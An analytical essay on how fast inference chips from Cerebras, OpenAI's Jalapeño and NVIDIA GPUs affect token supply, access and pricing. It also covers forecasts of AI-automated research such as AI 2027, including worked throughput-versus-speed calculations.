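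Specialised chips would add to the supply, which here includes only NVIDIA's GPUs, but they might also raise the minimum speed that users accept. If everyone came to expect 125 tokens per second instead of 50, the same GPUs could supply only about a seventh as many tokens, judging by SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek R1.

Demand would probably grow as well. An agent that writes continuously produces 4.7 million tokens a day at 54 tokens per second and 65 million at 750. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), expects cheaper AI to increase total use, which economists call the Jevons paradox. If she is right, more efficient chips could lower the cost of a token without ending the shortage.

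### Contracts and capacity

Prior (2026) reports in *$1 Billion OpenAI Deal Puts Cerebras Systems* that OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras through 2028. That would power 30,000 wafers at 25 kilowatts each, ignoring all other equipment. With one request in progress per wafer, at the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6, the wafers would generate about 30 million tokens per second in total. With six requests per wafer, roughly what Xie and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the total would be about 180 million if each request ran just as fast.

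The same power could run about 8,700 GB200 racks. These would generate 3.5 billion tokens per second by Epoch AI's estimate for short prompts, though each user would get tokens much more slowly. The comparison is very rough because Cerebras may handle more requests. But the contract probably does much more to make fast tokens available than to relieve a general shortage.

Cerebras may be able to improve the ratio. On an August earnings call, the company claimed that leaving prefill to AMD's GPUs would raise its systems' throughput fivefold at the same speed, according to *Cerebras电话会*, a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. It expected to install the first of these combined systems by the end of 2026.

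Cerebras also has to build what it has sold. Its outstanding orders were worth $26 billion at the end of the third quarter of 2026, and its adjusted revenue for that quarter was $231 million, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*. At that rate, filling the orders would take 28 years. OpenAI placed a significant portion of them. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, sees an opening to sell more hardware because buyers wait so long for GPUs, and the company has signed Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft as customers. But its total outstanding orders grew by only $1 billion in the quarter, so the newer deals may be small.

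OpenAI has larger plans for its own chip. It aims to have custom chips running 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Shan and colleagues give the next goal as 100 megawatts, a hundredth of that. Tan described the deployment planned for late 2026 as "small prototype development", and All About Circuits reports that he expects full output in the first half of 2028. Jalapeño can therefore do little to ease a shortage for most of 2027.

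### Competition for factories and memory

A new chip adds to the world's supply of tokens only if factories can make it in addition to existing chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs that could run short: advanced wafers from TSMC, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and HBM. Jalapeño needs all three, as GPUs do. TSMC makes both Jalapeño and Rubin on its 3-nanometre process, and Nishball and colleagues expected demand for that process to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026.

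High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending on AI chips rose from 52% at the beginning of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers increased their total component spending from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

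Ten gigawatts of Jalapeño racks, at about 160 kilowatts each, would contain 8 million chips with 1.7 billion gigabytes of HBM. That is more than twice the memory in all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. When response speed doesn't matter, Jalapeño doesn't use its memory much better than a GPU. In OpenAI's August test with DeepSeek R1, its peak throughput was 64 tokens per second for each gigabyte of HBM, compared with 57 for the GB300. For Kimi K2.5, the two were almost equal. Jalapeño lets OpenAI serve many more people if power is scarce, but if HBM is scarce, each Jalapeño may replace a GPU that someone else could have bought.

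Chips that keep the model in SRAM avoid this competition. Neither a Cerebras wafer nor a Groq 3 LPU needs HBM, so both become more attractive as HBM gets more expensive. Cerebras still needs wafers from TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which Epoch AI counts as advanced, and a single copy of Kimi K2.6 takes about 20 of them. Taalas's HC1 avoids both problems because it uses an older 6-nanometre process, but so far it runs only a small model. In systems that combine LPUs or wafers with GPUs, the GPUs still need HBM.

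### Who gets the benefit?

OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on running ChatGPT in 2025, or roughly 67 cents for each dollar it earned, according to AI News. If new chips halved the running costs of a provider with similar margins, it could cut its prices by a third and make the same profit per token, or keep its prices and double its profit.

Nishball and colleagues think the leading laboratories will keep most of the money. They estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% within a few months in early 2026. They think competition won't force prices down, because no laboratory has enough computing power to serve the whole market and customers don't regard open-weight models as close substitutes. Customers did gain from Opus 4.5, which cost a third as much per token as the previous Opus, although Nishball and colleagues believe Anthropic still earned a higher margin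 on it.

When OpenAI announced Jalapeño in June, it said that using AI to design better chips could lower the cost of computing and "help democratize access to advanced AI". Friar writes that OpenAI will pass efficiency gains on to users, and that having its own chip helps it negotiate with suppliers. Nishball and colleagues report that NVIDIA charges most customers similar prices for GPUs, so if it cut prices to compete with Jalapeño, smaller companies that can't afford to design a chip could benefit too. In May, however, they thought demand was strong enough for NVIDIA to raise its prices.

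The best evidence for broader access concerns models just below the frontier. OpenAI's free plan includes GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Cerebras expects to offer its fast service through Amazon Bedrock in early 2027, which would let ordinary Amazon customers use it without a large contract. The premium for moderate extra speed has also fallen. Anthropic's fast mode now costs twice the standard price, down from six times.

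For the strongest models, the evidence points more towards unequal access. Only OpenAI can use Jalapeño, and it first offered Ultrafast to selected customers. Nishball and colleagues complained in May that Anthropic was reserving Claude Code for subscribers who paid at least $100 a month. They also noted that Anthropic had announced its Mythos model at five times the price of Opus, and wrote that they would pay six times more again for a fast version. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of running the best models keeps rising, access may concentrate among organisations with large budgets.

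Both trends can continue at once. A student or small business that can wait a year will probably get today's best results for a fifth to a tenth of the price, with or without specialised chips. A firm whose rivals use the newest models can't wait that long. If those rivals can also afford to run the models at several times the normal speed, faster chips will widen their lead until there is enough capacity to lower the price of that speed.

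## What do faster chips change in forecasts of AI progress?

AI laboratories have their own reason to pay for speed, because their models now do part of the research behind the next models. Forecasters therefore try to estimate both how many AI researchers a laboratory can run and how fast each one works. Running more researchers can't always make up for slower ones. A thousand agents can test a thousand separate ideas at once, but if each idea depends on the result of the last one, only one agent can work at a time.

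### More copies or faster copies

With a fixed number of chips, the number of copies of a model that a laboratory can run at once is

copies = tokens per second from all chips / tokens per second per copy

In the GPU benchmark by SemiAnalysis, running about ten times faster for each user reduced total throughput to about 1/30. The same GPUs can therefore run only about 1/300 as many copies of a model, because they generate 1/30 as many tokens per second and each copy uses ten times as many.

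Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. Suppose a project needs W tokens in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps needs S tokens. Then

shortest time = the larger of S / (speed per copy) and W / (tokens per second from all chips)

The table applies this to 1,000 chips and two hypothetical projects, each with a chain of 10 million tokens. It counts all throughput as output, which overstates the number of copies. The last column shows a hypothetical chip that has a flatter curve and keeps 62% of its throughput at the higher speed.

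| | GPUs, slow | GPUs, fast | Flatter chip, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per copy | 25 tokens/s | 260 tokens/s | 260 tokens/s |
| Copies | 236,000 | 770 | 14,000 |
| Project of 10 billion tokens | 4.6 days | 14 hours | 11 hours |
| Project of 1 trillion tokens | 4.6 days | 58 days | 3.2 days |

The smaller project can keep only 1,000 copies busy on average, so nearly all the slow copies would be idle and the fast setting is much better. The larger project can keep 100,000 busy, which takes more tokens than the GPUs can generate on the fast setting, so the slow setting is better. For these GPUs, the two settings are equally good when a project can keep about 8,000 copies busy, or eight per GPU.

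The chip with the flatter curve of throughput against speed per user is better for both projects. OpenAI's Jalapeño came close to such a curve when running DeepSeek R1. It kept 62% of its peak throughput at 169 tokens per second per user, though that speed may be less than ten times its speed per user at peak throughput.

A laboratory can also divide its GPUs. If it ran the chain on 100 of them at high speed and everything else on 900 at low speed, the larger project would take 2.2 days instead of 4.6. But it would have to know in advance which steps belong to the chain, and researchers often learn this only afterwards.

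### The speeds assumed in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many AI researchers the leading company could run with 6% of its computing power. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and the last column shows how much the scenario assumes AI speeds up research.

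| 2027 | Copies | Speed per copy | All copies together | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 300,000 | 230 tokens/s | 69 million tokens/s | 4 times |
| Second quarter | 400,000 | 290 tokens/s | 116 million tokens/s | 10 times |
| Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 tokens/s | 180 million tokens/s | 50 times |
| Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 tokens/s | 258 million tokens/s | 2,000 times |

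Dean puts the average speed at around 20 times that of human thought. His summary gives higher figures for the end of 2027 (about a million copies at 500 words per second), which don't match his table.

He worked out two extremes for 1,000 of the large inference chips he expected the company to design for itself. In the first, each chip holds a complete 10-trillion-parameter model and serves 440 requests, which gives 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. In the second, ten chips share each model and serve ten requests, which gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. He assumed the company would choose something in between.

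Moving from the first extreme to the second makes each copy 30 times as fast but divides the number of copies by 440. If the curve is equally steep throughout, a tenfold increase in speed divides the number of copies by about 60, compared with 300 on the measured GPUs. So the scenario already assumes chips that are much better than GPUs at trading copies for speed.

The fast extreme of 1,350 tokens per second looks too optimistic, because it assumes that communication between chips is never a bottleneck. Dean's model has 250 layers, so at that speed each layer would have to finish in 3 microseconds. With the H100 delays that Erdil used, the four exchanges between chips in each layer would by themselves take 27 microseconds. At 230 tokens per second, each layer would have to finish in 17 microseconds, which may be possible on newer hardware.

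The fastest services of late 2026 have already reached the scenario's speeds. GPT-6 Astra runs at up to 300 tokens per second on Ultrafast, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at up to 750 on Cerebras wafers. But at standard speed, Astra produces 54 tokens per second, a quarter of what Dean assumed for early 2027. One of Dean's tables also counts runs through the model rather than tokens. With speculative decoding, a run can yield several tokens, so real services may be further behind than they look.

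The number of copies is much further from Dean's figure of 300,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites a report OpenAI published in November. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to about 1.9 agents running around the clock. At that rate, a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 researchers would have about 3,800 agents running at once, about one-eightieth of Dean's figure. But OpenAI's figure had grown elevenfold, and two more increases of that size would take the laboratory past 300,000.

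A large company could get the hardware for so many copies. Dean's fleet for the first quarter has as much memory bandwidth as 150,000 Rubin GPUs or about 190,000 Jalapeño chips. OpenAI won't have that many Jalapeños in early 2027, so it would have to do most of the work on GPUs, which have a steeper curve.

Faster models and more copies of them explain little of the acceleration in the scenario. Between the first and last quarters, the total number of tokens per second rises less than fourfold, while the research speedup rises 500-fold. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that the models become far more capable researchers. A one-year delay in fast chips would reduce the speedup only by a factor of a few.

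### Later forecasts

The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts start from how much AI already speeds up the work of laboratories. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human engineers than its coding AI. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so the wait is

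doubling time × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 21 months, or about May 2028.

A faster chip could affect this calculation by raising the uplift, u. If it immediately raised u from 2 to 2.5 and the doubling time stayed the same, the milestone would come about three months sooner. For the milestone to come a year sooner, the chip would have to raise u to more than 6.

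By November the group's forecasts had changed a lot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

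Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure. In August the group had judged that progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

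One of the forecasters' methods extrapolates research taste, meaning the ability to choose good experiments. Others extrapolate the uplift that employees report or the share of tasks that AI has taken over at Anthropic. The forecasters also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Their summary doesn't list token generation speed as an input to any of these methods.

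Forecasts of AI progress can reasonably leave out a separate adjustment for chip speed, up to a point. Measured uplift from AI already includes the effect of the speed of the models employees use, so adding a bonus for fast chips would count part of the benefit twice. But extrapolating from that uplift could miss a sudden change, for example if a laboratory that had rationed fast tokens received enough chips to give them to every agent.

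The evidence behind the shift is also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the gain came from better models, more copies or faster copies.

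### What faster tokens don't shorten

OpenAI's November figures describe which research tasks agents can do. The first two rows cover tasks that would take a person the stated time.

| Tasks completed without human help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | not given | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models | not given | 25% |

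The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may partly reflect better delegation. The last two rows come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents did well at monitoring training runs, but running the agent faster probably helps least there because it spends most of its time waiting for the run.

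When an agent gets stuck, it has to wait for a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that more than half of successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. Suppose an agent works for two hours, stops once to ask a question, and gets an answer after 30 minutes. If it generated tokens ten times as fast, the job would take 42 minutes instead of 150, and the agent would spend most of that time waiting for the answer.

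So far OpenAI's researchers seem to use their growing budgets mainly to run more agents. More than two thirds had at least four running at once at the daily peak. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest spending at $23,000. At the full Ultrafast price, six times the standard rate, the median researcher's usage would cost $14,400 a day. Some researchers already spend more than that, so the price alone wouldn't rule out fast tokens for the most urgent work.

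Experiments are a harder limit on AI progress, because generating tokens faster barely helps an agent that mostly waits for experiments to finish, and the experiments need chips too. In *AI 2027*, experiments use 35% of the leading company's computing power by late 2027, while running the AI researchers uses 6%. Dean kept the AI researchers' share low because running more of them would leave too little computing power for the experiments they wanted to run.

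The same limit means that only a small share of a company's agents can be very fast. Suppose a company uses 6% of its computing power for slow agents and wants the same number of agents at ten times the speed. On the measured GPU curve, it needs 300 times as many chips for them, or 18 times its total computing power. With the flatter chip in the earlier example, it needs about 17 times as many, which is all of its computing power. Even with a chip that lost no throughput at high speed, it would need 60% of its computing power, and would have to take some of that from experiments or training.

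*My Takeaways From AI 2027* sets out the sceptics' wider argument that progress depends on computing power, which AI researchers can't quickly increase. The scenario counters that smarter researchers use the available computing power better, and that about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020 came from such improvements. Sceptics reply that finding these improvements takes experiments, which also need computing power.

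The scenario's answer relies on researchers being smarter, so it doesn't apply much to models that are only faster. A faster copy of the same model proposes the same experiments sooner, but they take just as long to run. It could still use the extra time to think harder about which experiment to run next, so speed can partly substitute for capability in choosing experiments.

Training also takes time. In August the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train a new AI system with each software improvement to its forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead gave a 25% chance that serial steps the model might still leave out would make it take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic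 from accelerating further over the next year.

### Training by trial and error

Fast chips could directly shorten reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The next round begins with the adjusted model. The attempts are ordinary text generation, and the model may reason or use tools for hours in a single attempt.

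If no round can end until its longest attempt finishes, speed per user matters as well as throughput. Suppose each round has 10,000 attempts averaging 30,000 tokens, the longest is 100,000 tokens, and adjusting the parameters takes 5 minutes. The table uses the same 1,000 chips as before.

| | GPUs, slow | GPUs, fast | Flatter chip, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest attempt | 67 min | 6.4 min | 6.4 min |
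| Generating all the tokens | 0.8 min | 25 min | 1.4 min |
| One round, with the adjustment | 72 min | 30 min | 11 min |
| 1,000 rounds | 50 days | 21 days | 8 days |

The slow GPUs generate most of the tokens quickly, then wait more than an hour for the last few attempts to finish. A laboratory can avoid some of this waiting by starting the next round early, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself, which can make training less stable. The laboratory could also move the longest attempts to faster chips.

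Hardwired chips are unsuitable for this work because the parameters change after every round. A Cerebras wafer could load a full set of new parameters in about 0.3 seconds, despite its slow external connection. A subtler problem is that different chips, or parameters stored at lower precision, give slightly different probabilities for each token. The training software uses these probabilities, so laboratories have to correct for the difference.

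The benefit of faster rounds of reinforcement learning depends on how much that training improves a model. Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model that using 100 times more computing power to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that matching the first gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the data too limited to support such a firm figure, and thinks the methods have probably become much more efficient since then.

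Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. If so, both the training attempts and the finished model's answers get longer with each generation, and chips have to get faster just to keep the waiting time the same.

### Measuring more than the best score

When GPT-5.6 Sol moved to Ultrafast, it did the same work much faster but no better, so a forecaster who follows only the highest benchmark score would have missed the change. A record score can also be less useful than it looks if each answer takes hours or costs thousands of dollars.

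One remedy is to limit both time and money and count the tasks a model completes within those limits. In the earlier example of an agent that writes 180,000 tokens with GPT-6 Astra, a limit of 30 minutes and $20 would leave only Fast mode, because standard speed would be too slow and Ultrafast too expensive. Benchmark developers could publish results for several limits, because a research laboratory and a small business would choose different ones.

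Another approach holds the score constant and tracks the time and price needed to reach it. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, the cost of reaching the same score fell to about a third. The number of tokens fell even more, so at an equal speed per user the answers would arrive almost nine times sooner, and a price index alone would not show most of that speedup.

For forecasts of automated research, the most useful number may be how many tasks a laboratory's agents can finish in a day on its own chips:

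successful tasks per day = p × R × 86,400 / n

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed, n is the number of tokens per attempt, and R is the number of tokens per second that all the chips together deliver at a given speed per user. Suppose a task takes 2 million tokens and agents succeed 46% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for 2–4 hour tasks. The 1,000 GPUs would complete about 117,000 tasks a day at the slow setting, each taking 22 hours of writing, or 4,000 a day at the fast setting, each taking about 2 hours. A forecaster needs both figures, because the number of tasks limits how many ideas a laboratory can test at once, and the time per task limits how soon it can build on the results.

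OpenAI already publishes success rates by task length, and benchmarks such as InferenceX measure throughput at different speeds for open-weight models. To apply the formula to a leading laboratory, outsiders would also need to know how many tokens its agents use per task, how many chips it reserves for them, and how fast it runs them.
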